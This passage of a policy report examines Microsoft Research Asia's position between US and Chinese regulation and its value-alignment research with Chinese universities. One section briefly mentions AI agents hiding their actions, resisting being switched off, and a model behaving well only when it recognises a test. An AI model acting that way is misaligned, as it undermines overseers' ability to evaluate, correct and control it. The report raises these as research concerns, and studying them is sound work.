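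Smith's arrangement deals with official requests to the company, but it would do little to stop a security officer from quietly approaching one researcher. That researcher could hand over only what he or she can access, so Microsoft's limits on access to unreleased models are probably better protection than Smith's refusals.

Nobody at the hearing connected the 2023 hack to the lab, which suggests that Chinese spies have other ways into Microsoft. But Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that nobody yet knew how the hackers had got the key, so the lab's involvement cannot be ruled out.

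The worry about staff is well founded. In May 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Democrats invite Microsoft to advise Congress on CCP AI race* pointed out that the lab had trained thousands of researchers who went on to other employers in China. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Microsoft Aided an Adversary's AI Ambitions* accuses Microsoft of training a generation of Chinese experts in return for talent and market access. The careers of the lab's alumni mostly support this for the lab's early years.

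But it is a poor argument for closing the lab now. If only a third of its roughly 200 researchers agreed to move abroad, as happened with the engineers in 2024, closure would put more than 130 experienced people on the Chinese job market at once.

The evidence linking the lab to Chinese surveillance is stronger for its people than for its technology. Lab alumni helped found Megvii, and two of the ResNet researchers later joined it. The Foundation for American Innovation accuses Microsoft of passing on tools that strengthened China's military and surveillance state, but nobody appears to have traced a particular police system to particular work by the lab.

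Some of the critics sell research on this subject. Isaac Stone Fish runs a firm that tracks companies' exposure to China. In *Congressional Testimony* (Stone Fish, 2024), he asked senators why it matters that Microsoft "partners with the Communist Party of China". Hawley led the panel with Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who had worked with Hawley on AI regulation.

### The defence

Smith and Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft Research when the New York Times article appeared, defend the lab in public. Bill Gates has long backed it too, according to the text that tech4sn reproduces. Their main argument is about talent. Lee and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told colleagues that the lab had produced critical breakthroughs.

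Besides ResNet, *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) cites the Swin Transformer, a model for interpreting images whose paper won the best paper award at a leading conference, and notes that the lab's inventions belong to an American company. That ownership is a good reason for Microsoft to keep the lab but a weaker one for the United States to allow it, because Microsoft's competitors, including Chinese ones, could use ResNet as soon as it was online.

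Smith also argues that the United States needs to learn from other countries. "The lesson of history is that countries succeed when they learn from the world," he told The New York Times. He repeated the idea to Gimenez but gave no example of anything Microsoft had learned in China before its competitors did. The claim is plausible because researchers in Beijing hear about work in progress from interns and friends at other companies. But Microsoft's limits on the lab make this access less valuable, because they keep its staff away from the military-linked universities that Washington would most like to know about.

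Smith gave Gimenez one other reason for Microsoft to stay in China, unrelated to the lab. He said the company protects the trade secrets of American companies that do business there by storing their data in its data centres.

Defenders outside Microsoft often point out that the lab publishes its work, which leaves less to steal. This is a fair reply to the fear of spying, but not to the complaint about training, which passes on skills nobody can get from a paper. It is also an awkward argument for keeping the lab, because Americans could still read the work if the same people published it for another employer.

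### What Microsoft considered

Microsoft privately considered leaving the Chinese market altogether in 2023, according to the Reuters article carried by The Standard, because some executives believed the political risk outweighed the revenue. China brought in about 1.5 percent of Microsoft's sales, or roughly $3 billion a year.

Microsoft stayed in China for two reasons, according to Reuters' sources. The first was a profitable business selling cloud services and Western AI models to Chinese companies with customers abroad, such as TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The second, which was the only one related to research, was that Microsoft believed it needed a presence in China to reach the country's engineers.

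Two people told Reuters that Microsoft had also considered closing the lab. They did not say when, but it was probably by June 2023, when the lab was already applying for Canadian visas.

That is hard to reconcile with Peter Lee's statement in January 2024 that there had been "no discussion or advocacy to close Microsoft Research Asia". The same New York Times article cites four people who said that the idea of closing or moving the lab had come up, although Microsoft's leaders supported keeping it. Lee may have meant that nobody had formally proposed it. Taken literally, his statement is probably wrong, because insiders told two news organisations otherwise, two and a half years apart. The two groups of insiders may overlap, but Microsoft's spokesperson did not address the company's deliberations over China when Reuters asked about them in 2026. Lee also had a good reason to deny the story,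 because rival employers in Beijing would have exploited any doubt about the lab's future.

Microsoft's accounts of the 2024 relocation offers also differed. Smith testified to Green that the 700 or 800 engineers would have to leave China to keep the jobs they had. A few weeks earlier, Microsoft had told China Daily that they could stay. Both could be true if those who stayed would have moved to other work, but each audience heard the version it was likely to prefer.

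The Biden administration privately asked Microsoft about the lab while drafting limits on American investment in sensitive Chinese technology, two people told The New York Times. The White House declined to comment, and neither the questions nor the answers are public. The final rules largely exempt an American company's own subsidiaries. Officials had therefore considered the lab and still let Microsoft keep funding it, though the exemption helps every American multinational and they may not have written it with Microsoft in mind.

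### Hawley's bill

On 29 January 2025, a year after telling Microsoft to shut the lab, Hawley introduced S. 321, a bill that would force it to close. Days earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed American investors with a cheap and capable model. Hawley argued in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) that any money or data that goes into Chinese AI will end up being used against the United States.

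These are the clauses in AGORA's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) that matter to the lab.

| Clause | What it would do | Effect on the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Section 3 | Ban the import and export of AI technology and intellectual property between the United States and China, from 180 days after enactment | Redmond and Beijing could not exchange code, models or methods |
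| New section 2742(a) of the criminal code | Ban AI research and development in China, or with Chinese organisations and Chinese citizens who work for them | The Beijing and Shanghai sites would have to stop all AI work |
| New section 2742(b) | Ban passing information about AI research directly to or from China | Researchers in Vancouver could not discuss their work with Beijing |
| New section 2743 | Fine organisations up to $100 million and individuals up to $1 million, and take away their federal contracts, licences and grants | Microsoft would risk its business with the US government |
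| Section 5 | Ban owning or lending to Chinese organisations that do AI research and also aid China's military-civil fusion strategy, surveillance or human rights abuses | Microsoft would have to give up the lab under this clause only if the lab did one of these things |

The bans apply to "United States persons", which means American companies and universities, citizens and green-card holders wherever they live, and anything they control. Microsoft controls the lab, so the lab is a US person. The organisations that US persons must avoid include all companies, universities and research centres organised under Chinese law, even those with no military links. The Beijing lab very likely belongs to this group too. If so, an American who worked there would break the law by helping a colleague.

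The bill defines "research" as any systematic study aimed at fuller scientific knowledge. The definition includes training in research techniques outside formal teaching, so it would cover the lab's interns. "Artificial intelligence" includes almost any software that helps to make decisions or collects data, so the lab could hardly avoid the bill by changing its subject. The Vancouver site could keep operating, even with Chinese citizens on its staff, if it cut its ties to colleagues in China. Staff in Hong Kong could not continue their work, because the bill counts the city as part of China.

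A $100 million fine is about four hours of Microsoft's 2023 sales. Losing federal contracts would be much worse for both Microsoft and the government, which gets an estimated 85 percent of its productivity software from the company. The government could also sue for three times its losses. An immigrant convicted under the research ban could face deportation, because the bill adds the offence to the "aggravated felonies" in immigration law. Wilful breaches of the import and export bans would carry the ordinary criminal penalties for export offences, which go up to 20 years in prison.

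The bill would outlaw joint safety research between American and Chinese companies, because it makes no exception based on the purpose of the work. An American company could not run a shared study with Alibaba or send it an unpublished test for dangerous answers. Even a private warning about a flaw in a model could count as information about AI research, and the ban covers information from China as well as to it. The bill's effect on published papers is less clear. The ban on passing information applies only to sending it "directly", which may allow posting it on a public website, but the export ban has no such limit. Gupta and Reddie argue that code an American posts online would be an export if a Chinese organisation downloaded it. The Commerce Department could restore the current exemption for published work in its regulations, but the bill doesn't require it to.

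Gupta and Reddie accept Hawley's concern about how China uses AI but object to the bill's breadth. American AI depends on free software to which engineers at Chinese companies contribute, such as PyTorch, the most popular toolkit for building neural networks. A company could hardly prove that it had imported none of their code. The bill would also end the exemption from export controls that the government has given fundamental research since the 1980s. Gupta and Reddie doubt that the Justice and Commerce departments have enough people to enforce the bill.

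Some of their criticism is weaker. Section 5 of the bill is narrower than the ban on all investment in Chinese AI that they describe. They also found that 19 percent of American AI papers have a Chinese co-author, while only 10 percent of Chinese papers have an American one, and concluded that Americans seek out Chinese partners more often than the reverse. But both percentages count the same joint papers, first as a share of American output and then as a share of the larger Chinese output, so we can't tell from the figures who approached whom. A ban would still affect a larger share of American papers than of Chinese ones.

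Hawley's reasoning has a weakness too. It assumes that Chinese AI still depends heavily on American help, which is doubtful given that China produced DeepSeek.

Gupta and Reddie predicted that the bill would not pass without major changes, and it has not become law. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though Hawley could reintroduce it.

### Why the lab is still open

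The law has protected the lab more than anything else. Export rules do not apply to published research and seldom restrict unpublished AI research, so the government would need a new statute or an unusual presidential order to close the lab.

Congress has shown little interest in such a statute, and in 2026 its attention was elsewhere. In June two senior Republican senators urged the Trump administration to curb Chinese citizens' access to America's national laboratories, according to IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny* (2026). Those are government facilities, and some do nuclear weapons research. Horizon Advisory's list of ten papers had given Congress material to use against Microsoft's lab, but no bill or congressional letter from 2026 appears to name the lab.

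Microsoft's standing in Washington has helped, although the evidence for this is general. At the end of the 2024 hearing, Green thanked Smith for spending time in members' offices. Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, told Smith that the country had "no plan B" if Microsoft failed. Less than a year later, Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee called Smith to testify at a hearing on beating China in AI. Jimmy Quinn, who covers national security for National Review, compared Smith's answers on the intelligence law with those of TikTok, which also promised to refuse Chinese requests. Congress did not believe TikTok and voted to force its sale. Quinn found the House committee less hostile to Smith, but thought it was losing patience.

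Microsoft's own limits on the lab have probably mattered least. They gave Smith something to tell senators and kept the lab out of some work that could have caused a scandal. But they could not satisfy Hawley, who objects to any partnership with China on AI. The lab also seems to have broken them, and Microsoft suffered no visible penalty.

The greater danger to the lab may now come from a dispute over Microsoft's business with ByteDance rather than over research. In November 2026, CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance* (2026) cited a report that Microsoft might let ByteDance use OpenAI's models through its cloud. The House committee on China asked Microsoft for a briefing. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, accused Microsoft of arming ByteDance while holding crucial Pentagon contracts.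 He did not mention the lab. But sales to companies like ByteDance were one of the two reasons Microsoft stayed in China in 2023. If Congress forces Microsoft to end those sales, it may consider leaving again, and the lab could close even if no law requires it.

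## What does Beijing allow, and what does it want from the lab?

Microsoft also needs the Chinese government's tolerance to keep the lab open, and so far has had it. Chinese officials do not appear to have punished the lab or stopped any of its research. But since 2020 they have written rules that could keep a Chinese researcher from sending some unpublished AI work abroad, and in 2026 they began to decide which AI experts at private companies may travel. These rules are now a greater risk than American ones for a Chinese researcher who wants to share safety findings with a US company.

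### Good relations and falling sales

When Bill Gates first visited China in 1994, President Jiang Zemin advised him to study Chinese history, according to the Reuters article carried by The Standard. Microsoft later invested in start-up incubators with the government and complied with its censorship. When Google was about to leave China in 2010 over censorship and hacking, Gates and Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, suggested that Google was overreacting. Crozier, Microsoft's former China head, told Reuters that "we never had a crisis" with the government.

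These relations did not protect Microsoft's sales. By the mid-2010s, revelations that American companies had helped Washington spy abroad had made Chinese officials suspicious of Western software. Satya Nadella, Ballmer's successor, personally negotiated a special edition of Windows 10 with the finance ministry, but only a few agencies adopted it. Around the same time, in 2017, the government introduced purchasing guidelines for "safe and reliable" technology. Microsoft says the government has never accepted a foreign operating system as meeting them.

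Agencies can still buy Windows, but staff who choose it have to run more security checks and seek extra approval, according to Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy. Reuters reviewed six official purchasing guides from December 2023 to May 2026. Five did not recommend Microsoft, and the sixth listed the special edition of Windows 10 subject to "additional management requirements".

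The lab was largely safe from this policy because it has no product for a Chinese company to replace. Chinese officials have not said publicly what they want from the lab today, but their general policy is to attract foreign research. In January 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued measures to encourage foreign companies to open research centres, including quicker security reviews of the data they send abroad. China has gained trained people from the lab, which teaches Chinese students at Microsoft's expense and gives some experts a reason not to move to California. The government therefore probably cares more about keeping the lab's people in China than about what they publish, and is more likely to object to the moves to Vancouver than to any paper.

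### The intelligence law and the 25 requests

The duty to cooperate with the intelligence services, which Gimenez raised with Smith at the 2024 hearing, comes from Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law. The article also requires organisations and citizens to keep secret what they learn about intelligence work. Anyone who obstructs intelligence officers can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted in serious cases. The duty to cooperate very likely applies to Microsoft's Chinese subsidiaries and the Chinese citizens who work for them.

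No foreign company appears to have announced that it received a request under this law. That is weak evidence that none has received one, because the duty of secrecy would forbid the announcement. Chinese security agencies have acted openly against foreign companies in other ways. In March 2023 they raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for its clients, and detained five Chinese employees. A revised Counter-Espionage Law, which took effect that July, covers illegally giving foreigners data related to "national security and interests", even if the data are not state secrets. A report on how to break the safeguards of a model that Chinese ministries use could plausibly count as such data.

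In 2023 a US senator asked how often the Chinese government had requested user data from Microsoft's Chinese operations, under the national security law or for any other reason. Microsoft answered that it had received 25 legal requests from Chinese law enforcement in 2021 and 2022, rejected all of them and released no customer data. Its compliance team rejects requests that are not valid and compulsory, so Microsoft may have rejected these because the police used the wrong procedure, rather than in defiance of lawful orders.

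The figure also leaves out much of what matters to the lab. It counts requests from law enforcement, and Microsoft did not say whether the intelligence services had made any. It covers only customers' data, so it would not include a demand for research code or an unpublished paper. It also does not seem to include requests to 21Vianet, which runs Microsoft's cloud in mainland China. 21Vianet is contractually required to follow Microsoft's policy on such requests, but Microsoft did not say how many 21Vianet had received.

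The figure would not include a quiet approach to one researcher either, and Microsoft would have little warning of which employees might feel obliged to help. It told the same senator that it does not ask employees whether they belong to the Communist Party.

### Sending data abroad

Two laws that took effect in late 2021, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, restrict what data can leave China. Depending on the type and amount of data, a company may have to pass a government security assessment, sign a standard contract with the foreign recipient, or get a certificate. A company must pass the assessment to send "important data" abroad, meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public health.

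The government relaxed the system in March 2024. Data from academic cooperation can now leave China without these steps if they contain no personal information and no important data. Companies can also assume their data are not "important" unless officials have told them or announced publicly that they are. Most safety findings should qualify. For example, a table showing how often a model answered questions about nerve agents contains no personal information, though a cautious lawyer might still worry about national security.

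Incident reports are harder to share. Suppose a Chinese company wanted to show an American one the conversation in which its chatbot gave a suicidal user dangerous advice. The log would contain health information, which the law treats as sensitive, so the company would need the standard contract or a certificate even for a single user. It could avoid this by making the log truly anonymous, but that would remove some of the detail that made it useful.

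In September 2025 Chinese authorities announced that they had penalised Dior's Shanghai subsidiary under these rules for sending customers' personal information to France without taking any of the three steps. They may now be looking at AI companies too. In September 2026 the Ukrainian site InternetUA, citing Gizmodo, reported that China's internet regulator was checking whether two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, had passed users' queries to Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. Safety teams often run real users' prompts through a rival's model to compare the answers, which could involve the same kind of transfer.

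### Export controls on algorithms

China also keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020 it began requiring licences for two kinds of AI: technology for recommending personalised content, and "AI interactive interface technology", whose listed examples include speech recognition and "interactive understanding". The Trump administration was trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok at the time, and the change gave the Chinese government a veto over any sale that included the app's recommendation algorithm.

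A company that wants to export a restricted technology needs preliminary approval before it starts substantive negotiations with the foreign party. After signing a contract, it must apply for an export licence. This procedure would work poorly for a safety exchange, because two safety teams would struggle to work out what to share if they needed permission to discuss it.

It is unclear how much safety research the catalogue covers. The entry on interactive interfaces predates ChatGPT by two years, and its other examples, such as microphone arrays, suggest that officials had voice assistants in mind. An official could still apply the phrase "interactive understanding" to a method for making a chatbot follow instructions, but applying it to a set of test questions would be a stretch.

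Speech recognition was one of the lab's first subjects. Read literally, the rules could require a Chinese licence before the Beijing lab sends an unpublished speech recognition method to Redmond. Neither Microsoft nor the government has said whether the lab applies for such licences. The rules probably don't cover published papers, since they concern transfers through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation. But unlike the American rules, they appear to contain no general exemption for fundamental research.

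The Chinese government's strongest recent action against a foreign company came in April 2026, when it ordered Meta and Manus to undo Meta's purchase of Manus for about $2 billion. Manus is an AI start-up that began in China and moved to Singapore, but the government was still able to act against it after the move. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), an Associated Press story, linked the decision to apparent concern about the transfer of advanced technology. Microsoft has only moved its own employees, so the government has no sale to reverse, but Microsoft might now find another Vancouver Plan harder to carry out.

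### Who needs permission to travel

Bloomberg first reported on 26 May 2026, citing unnamed people, that Chinese government agencies had begun to require some AI experts at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before any trip abroad. The people affected were a mix of founders, executives and researchers. The original report is Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), and ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026) carries it in full.

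China has long controlled the travel of nuclear scientists, prominent academics and managers of state companies. Some private-sector AI engineers already had to report their trips, and in 2025 officials told leading AI researchers to avoid the United States but did not ban visits. The new requirement goes further because it applies to travel to any country.

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval too, even for short trips. A summary of that report by the Taiwanese site Newtalk, *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), noted that the measures are not a complete ban. Bloomberg's sources said the government plans to extend them to more people over time.

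None of the people in these reports works for a foreign lab. But Bloomberg's sources said officials choose people for their importance to the country, not just their seniority or employer, and those criteria would not rule out a leading researcher at the Beijing lab. Most of the lab's staff are probably not on the list, but outsiders can't be sure because it is secret.

A separate public regulation does cover the lab's Chinese staff. Article 4 of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, in force since 15 September and translated by Sinocism (2026), lets officials stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if the person has broken rules such as those on technology exports and the breach may endanger industrial or technological security. A Kyodo report relayed by the Thai site RYT9 said the targets include Chinese employees of foreign companies. Zhou (2026),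 in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, points out that these bans have no fixed time limit. Officials must normally give their reasons in writing, but they can keep the ban secret from the person if notice might affect national security.

Chinese officials deny that they are restricting ordinary travel. In the state-run Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities* (2026), a professor at a police university stressed that both conditions must hold and that academic exchanges are not a target. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at a Chinese firm, also conclude that officials cannot use the regulation to restrict people merely because of their job or employer. But the approvals that Bloomberg described seem to do roughly that, so they must have some other basis, perhaps an unpublished one. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in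 Singapore, told AFP that outsiders won't know how widely officials apply the regulation until there are cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

Song and Guan advise companies to take particular care when they relocate a core team or when an employee joins an overseas competitor. Microsoft's transfers to Vancouver could count as relocating a core team, and a Chinese safety researcher who took a job at an American AI company would be joining an overseas competitor.

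Under another pair of rules, China could punish the lab's staff for obeying Microsoft. Decrees from April 2026 let the government impose exit bans on employees of foreign companies who help enforce foreign sanctions against China, according to Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK (2026). The limits that Microsoft has described to the US Senate exclude academics at universities on the US Entity List, so managers in Beijing who turn those academics away could be at risk. It is unclear whether a limit that Microsoft chose for itself counts as enforcing a sanction, and no such case involving the lab is public.

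### Are Beijing's rules or Washington's tighter?

US export rules govern what leaves the United States, so they barely affect what a safety researcher at a Chinese AI company can tell an American company about her findings.

| What she wants to do | Chinese rules | US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a paper | Probably allow it if it contains no secrets or important data | Allow it |
| Send unpublished test results | Probably allow it on the same terms, if they also contain no personal information | Do not restrict receiving them |
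| Send an unpublished training method | May require a licence | Do not restrict receiving it |
| Get the American company's unpublished results in return | Do not generally restrict receiving them | Usually allow it, unless her employer is on the Entity List or the results contain controlled weapons information |
| Visit the American company for six months | May require travel approval | Require a visa, and a licence for any controlled technology she sees |

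For this researcher, Beijing's rules are tighter than Washington's. They apply to what she sends and whether she can travel, and they are harder to predict. An American company can check the Entity List and ask the Commerce Department for an opinion, but she may not learn that she needs approval to travel until an official tells her. If she shares too much, she could lose the right to leave China, while an American company would usually face a fine.

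US rules determine what the American company can give the Chinese researcher in return. They matter most if she works for a listed organisation or needs restricted chips. An exchange in which only the Chinese side contributes would probably not last long.

Microsoft, rather than either government, is the main obstacle for a researcher at the Beijing lab who shares her findings with colleagues in Redmond. The company decides which unreleased models she can test, and so what she can find out about them. The Chinese government has not visibly interfered with the lab's papers or its daily contact with Redmond. Its known interventions in AI have concerned valuable companies and people, and no public case involves anyone who shared safety research.

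Chinese rules therefore restrict exchanges of staff more than exchanges of documents. Meeting in Singapore or Vancouver would ease an American company's worries about sending its methods to China, but it would not help a Chinese researcher who needs approval for every foreign trip. Having the Americans go to Beijing may be easier. They would have to describe the visit truthfully on their visa applications, because the new regulation lets China bar foreigners for one to five years for a false statement.

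## What AI safety research does the lab do with Chinese partners?

The lab works with Chinese universities mainly on measuring and aligning the values of language models. It also studies honesty, bias, toxic language and legal compliance. Its researchers test models that are already public and publish the results, so the work appears to need nothing that US export rules control. Very little of it concerns the most serious risks, such as people losing control of AI systems or using them to build weapons.

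### The Societal AI programme

Most of this work belongs to Societal AI, a programme led by Xing Xie, one of the lab's assistant managing directors. Microsoft Research's *Societal AI* (2023) lists three main tasks for the programme: finding better ways to evaluate AI, aligning it with diverse human values, and keeping increasingly autonomous models safe, reliable and controllable. The programme also has ten research questions, including one on control and one on how regulation should change and encourage global cooperation. Others cover fairness, jobs, learning and creativity.

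The programme's page names 12 projects or fellowship topics with outside academics. Five have leaders at universities in mainland China.

| University | Subject |
|---|---|
| Beijing Normal University, with Cambridge | Assessing the abilities of people and of large models |
| Tsinghua University | The effect of language models on occupations in China |
| Renmin University, law | Getting language models to comply with legal requirements |
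| Renmin University, AI | Simulating social behaviour with language models |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | A mathematical way to evaluate language models |

The other seven involve academics in Japan, South Korea, Hong Kong, Europe and Australia. Judging by their titles, none of the 12 is about weapons or loss of control.

Interns do much of the research. Xiaoyuan Yi, who works with Xie, lists 19 interns since 2022 in *Group Members and Collaborators*, 13 of them from universities in mainland China. One current intern, a joint doctoral student of the lab and USTC, joined Yi in April 2025, nearly a year after the US government put USTC on the Entity List. The internship fits the limit Microsoft described to the Senate, but not the stricter intern rule of 2022, unless Microsoft made an exception for joint doctorates.

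The lab also works with former staff. Xiting Wang and Jindong Wang both chaired lectures on responsible AI at the lab in late 2022. Xiting Wang then moved to Renmin University and co-wrote *Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2024), which maps language models onto a psychological theory of human values. Jindong Wang moved to William & Mary, a university in Virginia, and worked with the lab on the larger study described next.

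### Testing how models behave

*Value Compass Benchmarks* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether language models act on the values they seem to have. Many tests have a model choose the most ethical answer from a list. A model trained on a lot of writing about ethics can do this well and still behave badly when a user asks for help. The questions in fixed tests can also leak into the training data of later models.

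The team's online platform takes five steps to score a model:

1. It covers 27 values or types of safety. Ten are basic human values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security and benevolence, and five are moral foundations, such as fairness and loyalty. Six are traits that researchers found by studying language models themselves. The last six are areas of safety, including toxic language and malicious use.

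2. A language model writes new questions. The team tunes it to maximise *(1 − α)D + αI*. *D* measures how much the tested models differ in the values their answers express, and *I* measures how strongly the answers express any values at all. The setting *α* determines how much weight each gets. Without *I*, the generator could drift towards neutral questions, such as those about science.

3. Each tested model answers in its own words.

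4. A large language model picks out ideas in the answer, such as encouraging people to succeed. A smaller model, which the team trained for this task, matches them to a value such as achievement.

5. The platform averages the results into a score for each value. When a company releases a new model, the team can generate new questions and repeat the process.

The platform covers 33 models. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-70B-Chat got implausibly high scores on moral judgement tests and questionnaires, but much lower scores when they had to respond to realistic situations. In another, OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.3 looked almost identical on a fixed test but differed on the new questions. When asked about teaching methods, for example, o3-mini favoured learning by experience, while DeepSeek-R1 favoured standardised lessons. The team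 interpreted this as o3-mini valuing self-direction and DeepSeek-R1 valuing conformity.

The first result is more useful for safety because it suggests that a developer who relies on multiple-choice tests will think a model is safer than it is. The second result probably exaggerates how much the models differ in everyday use, because the generator searches for questions on which they disagree. One answer about schools is also weak evidence that a Chinese model values conformity. The platform's scores depend on language models to interpret the answers, and those models may be biased.

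The team also asked 15 people, including six researchers in AI safety or alignment, to try the platform. They found it informative and rated its ease of use 81.5 out of 100, but their opinions cannot show whether the platform's scores are accurate.

Five of the paper's 14 authors worked at the lab, six at Fudan, Tsinghua and Renmin universities, and three at American universities. The team took its safety categories from SALAD-Bench, a test that researchers at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory had published the year before. Safety knowledge therefore passed in both directions between the American-owned lab and Chinese institutions.

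### Finding the questions that divide models

*AdAEM* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the second step, writing the questions. Shitong Duan, a master's student at Fudan University, did the work as an intern at the lab. The email addresses on the paper suggest that four of its eight authors were at Fudan, three at the lab and one at North Carolina State University.

The method starts with a small set of general topics, such as overwork or renewable energy. It picks the most promising one, asks several models a question, and estimates which values their answers express. It then revises the question to get a higher score, adds related questions, and repeats until the questions stop improving.

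The score for a question is the sum, over all the models, of

*αᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ m) + (β/2) Σ |q − pᵢ|*

Here *pᵢ* is the distribution of values in one model's answers, and *m* is the weighted average of these distributions across the models. *KL* is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, so the first part is large when the models disagree. The second part compares each model's values with *q*, the values the question suggests. It penalises leading questions, which would make a model repeat the questioner's opinion. *αᵢ* and *β* are weights the researchers choose.

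If the models come from different countries, the method tends to find topics that divide cultures. If some of the models are very recent, it can find events that older models have not memorised. One question is about whether limits on campaign finance reduce the political influence of the rich, compared with unlimited contributions in the United States. The team generated 12,310 questions and used them to compare 16 models. The version presented at ICLR, a leading AI conference, has an additional author from Renmin University (Yao, Duan and colleagues, 2026).

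Han Jiang, a master's student at Tongji University, worked with Yi, Xie and others on a related method during an internship at the lab in 2024. Their paper, *Raising the Bar* (2024), borrows from exams in which a computer chooses each question according to how the student has done so far. The computer picks the question that gives the most information, measured as *c²p(1 − p)*. For a language model, *p* is the chance that its answer will be acceptable, and *c* is how sharply the question separates better models from worse ones. For a given *c*, a question gives the most information when the model is equally likely to pass or fail it, and only about a third as much when the model passes it nine times out of ten. The method writes new questions that the model is about equally likely to pass or fail, so it does not run out of suitable ones.

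### What the studies needed

All the models Yao and colleagues named were publicly available at the time of testing. Anyone could download the weights of the Llama models and DeepSeek-R1, and the others, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were available as commercial services. There is no sign that either team had an unreleased model from OpenAI or Microsoft.

Duan and colleagues needed only the models' answers, not their weights, and did not retrain any models. Yao and colleagues trained a small model to recognise values, but ordinary university computers could probably have handled that. The studies are published, so US export rules do not restrict sharing their results.

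Companies' own terms may have been a greater obstacle. Anthropic and Google did not offer Claude and Gemini to users in mainland China, and Yao and colleagues did not explain how they got access. The lab may have used accounts abroad, or the American co-authors may have run those tests. A Chinese university working alone could have found this part of the study harder, even though export controls did not cover the information involved.

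### How much of this is about the gravest risks?

The lab's work with Chinese partners is mostly about values, fairness and reliability, which are all safety subjects. People who worry about loss of control are also concerned about models that know the right answer but act differently. But Yao and colleagues tested how models answer questions, which is very different from testing whether an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) would hide its actions or resist being switched off. A capable model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only during the test.

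The platform's category of malicious use could include questions about weapons, but Yao and colleagues did not report any results on them. Their method could in principle find the point at which a model starts to help with a dangerous request. The team would then have to be much more careful with the questions and answers, since some could contain controlled information. Yao and colleagues already warned that people could use their results to find weaknesses in models.

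The work on Yi's list that comes closest to loss of control is about superalignment, the problem of keeping AI systems that are more capable than people in line with human intentions. It led to a survey and a paper setting out a vision for the field. The intern who worked on it came from Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, though the list does not include the other co-authors' names. No intern on the list worked on biological weapons or cyberattacks.

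Yi's list covers only one researcher's interns, and other people at the lab work on security. The lab and university co-authors have also published defences against the misuse of chatbots. In December 2022 the lab invited Pin-Yu Chen, an IBM scientist in New York, to lecture online about attacks on neural networks and how to resist them. He was sharing safety knowledge from one American company with another's researchers in Beijing, and Microsoft published a summary of the lecture on its website.

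The programme may now be moving closer to the most serious risks. In April 2026, Microsoft Research's *MSRA Honorary Scholars* (2026) advertised Beijing internships in Societal AI, with "AI Safety & Alignment" as the first of five subjects. The internships included work on making language models and agents reliable and ethical. But they also included building agents for education and office work, and the advertisement did not mention weapons or loss of control.

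### Why these subjects?

The best evidence suggests that this work came from the researchers' own interests and Microsoft's needs. *My Research Reflections 2025*, a personal essay apparently by Yi, describes a doctorate on generating literary text. After Yi joined Microsoft, someone asked the team to connect text generation with responsible AI. The team wrote seven papers in a year and a half, on subjects such as toxicity, bias and misinformation, so its members already had the right skills when they later moved on to values. Microsoft sells AI in many countries, which gives it a commercial reason to learn how its models' values compare with those of its customers.

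There is no direct evidence that Microsoft's limits on the lab shaped the choice of subject, but the limits probably made other subjects less attractive. Tests for dangerous abilities are most useful before a company releases a model, and Microsoft kept its Beijing researchers off the teams with early access to GPT-4. An American company would also have good reason to avoid producing weapons-related information in Beijing, where export rules and politics would both cause trouble. But these reasons can't fully explain the choice, because studying loss of control doesn't require weapons information, and researchers in Beijing can study it with models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose weights they can download.

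Chinese politics could have encouraged the lab's research on AI values or discouraged it. Since 2023 China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so Chinese universities have a practical reason to study how models acquire values. Renmin University's project on legal compliance is consistent with that. But the lab's main papers use theories from international psychology, and Yao and colleagues compare models with surveys of people in countries including Britain, China and the United States. Questions designed to provoke political disagreement would also be an odd choice for a team trying to avoid attention from Chinese officials.

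The Chinese government also does not seem to keep researchers away from the gravest risks, since Shanghai AI Laboratory studies them openly. Politics is therefore the weakest of the three explanations. A stronger test would be whether Microsoft Research Asia has ever proposed a joint study of weapons or loss of control and been refused, but no such proposal is public.

The lab's partners in these studies are academics, and no Chinese AI company has an author on *Value Compass Benchmarks* or *AdAEM*. DeepSeek's model was one of those tested, but the company did not take part in the research.

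## What do US and Chinese AI companies already share?

Microsoft Research Asia's partners in China are universities, and what it sends to Redmond stays within Microsoft. American and Chinese AI companies share products with each other much more readily than safety knowledge. Chinese companies pay to use American models, and American companies build on Chinese ones. Microsoft still gives some Chinese security firms early warnings about flaws in its software, though with less detail than before July 2025. Three Chinese AI developers have signed the same safety promises as their American rivals. But no leading American developer appears to have announced an arrangement to exchange unpublished safety findings with a Chinese one.

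### Chinese companies buy American models

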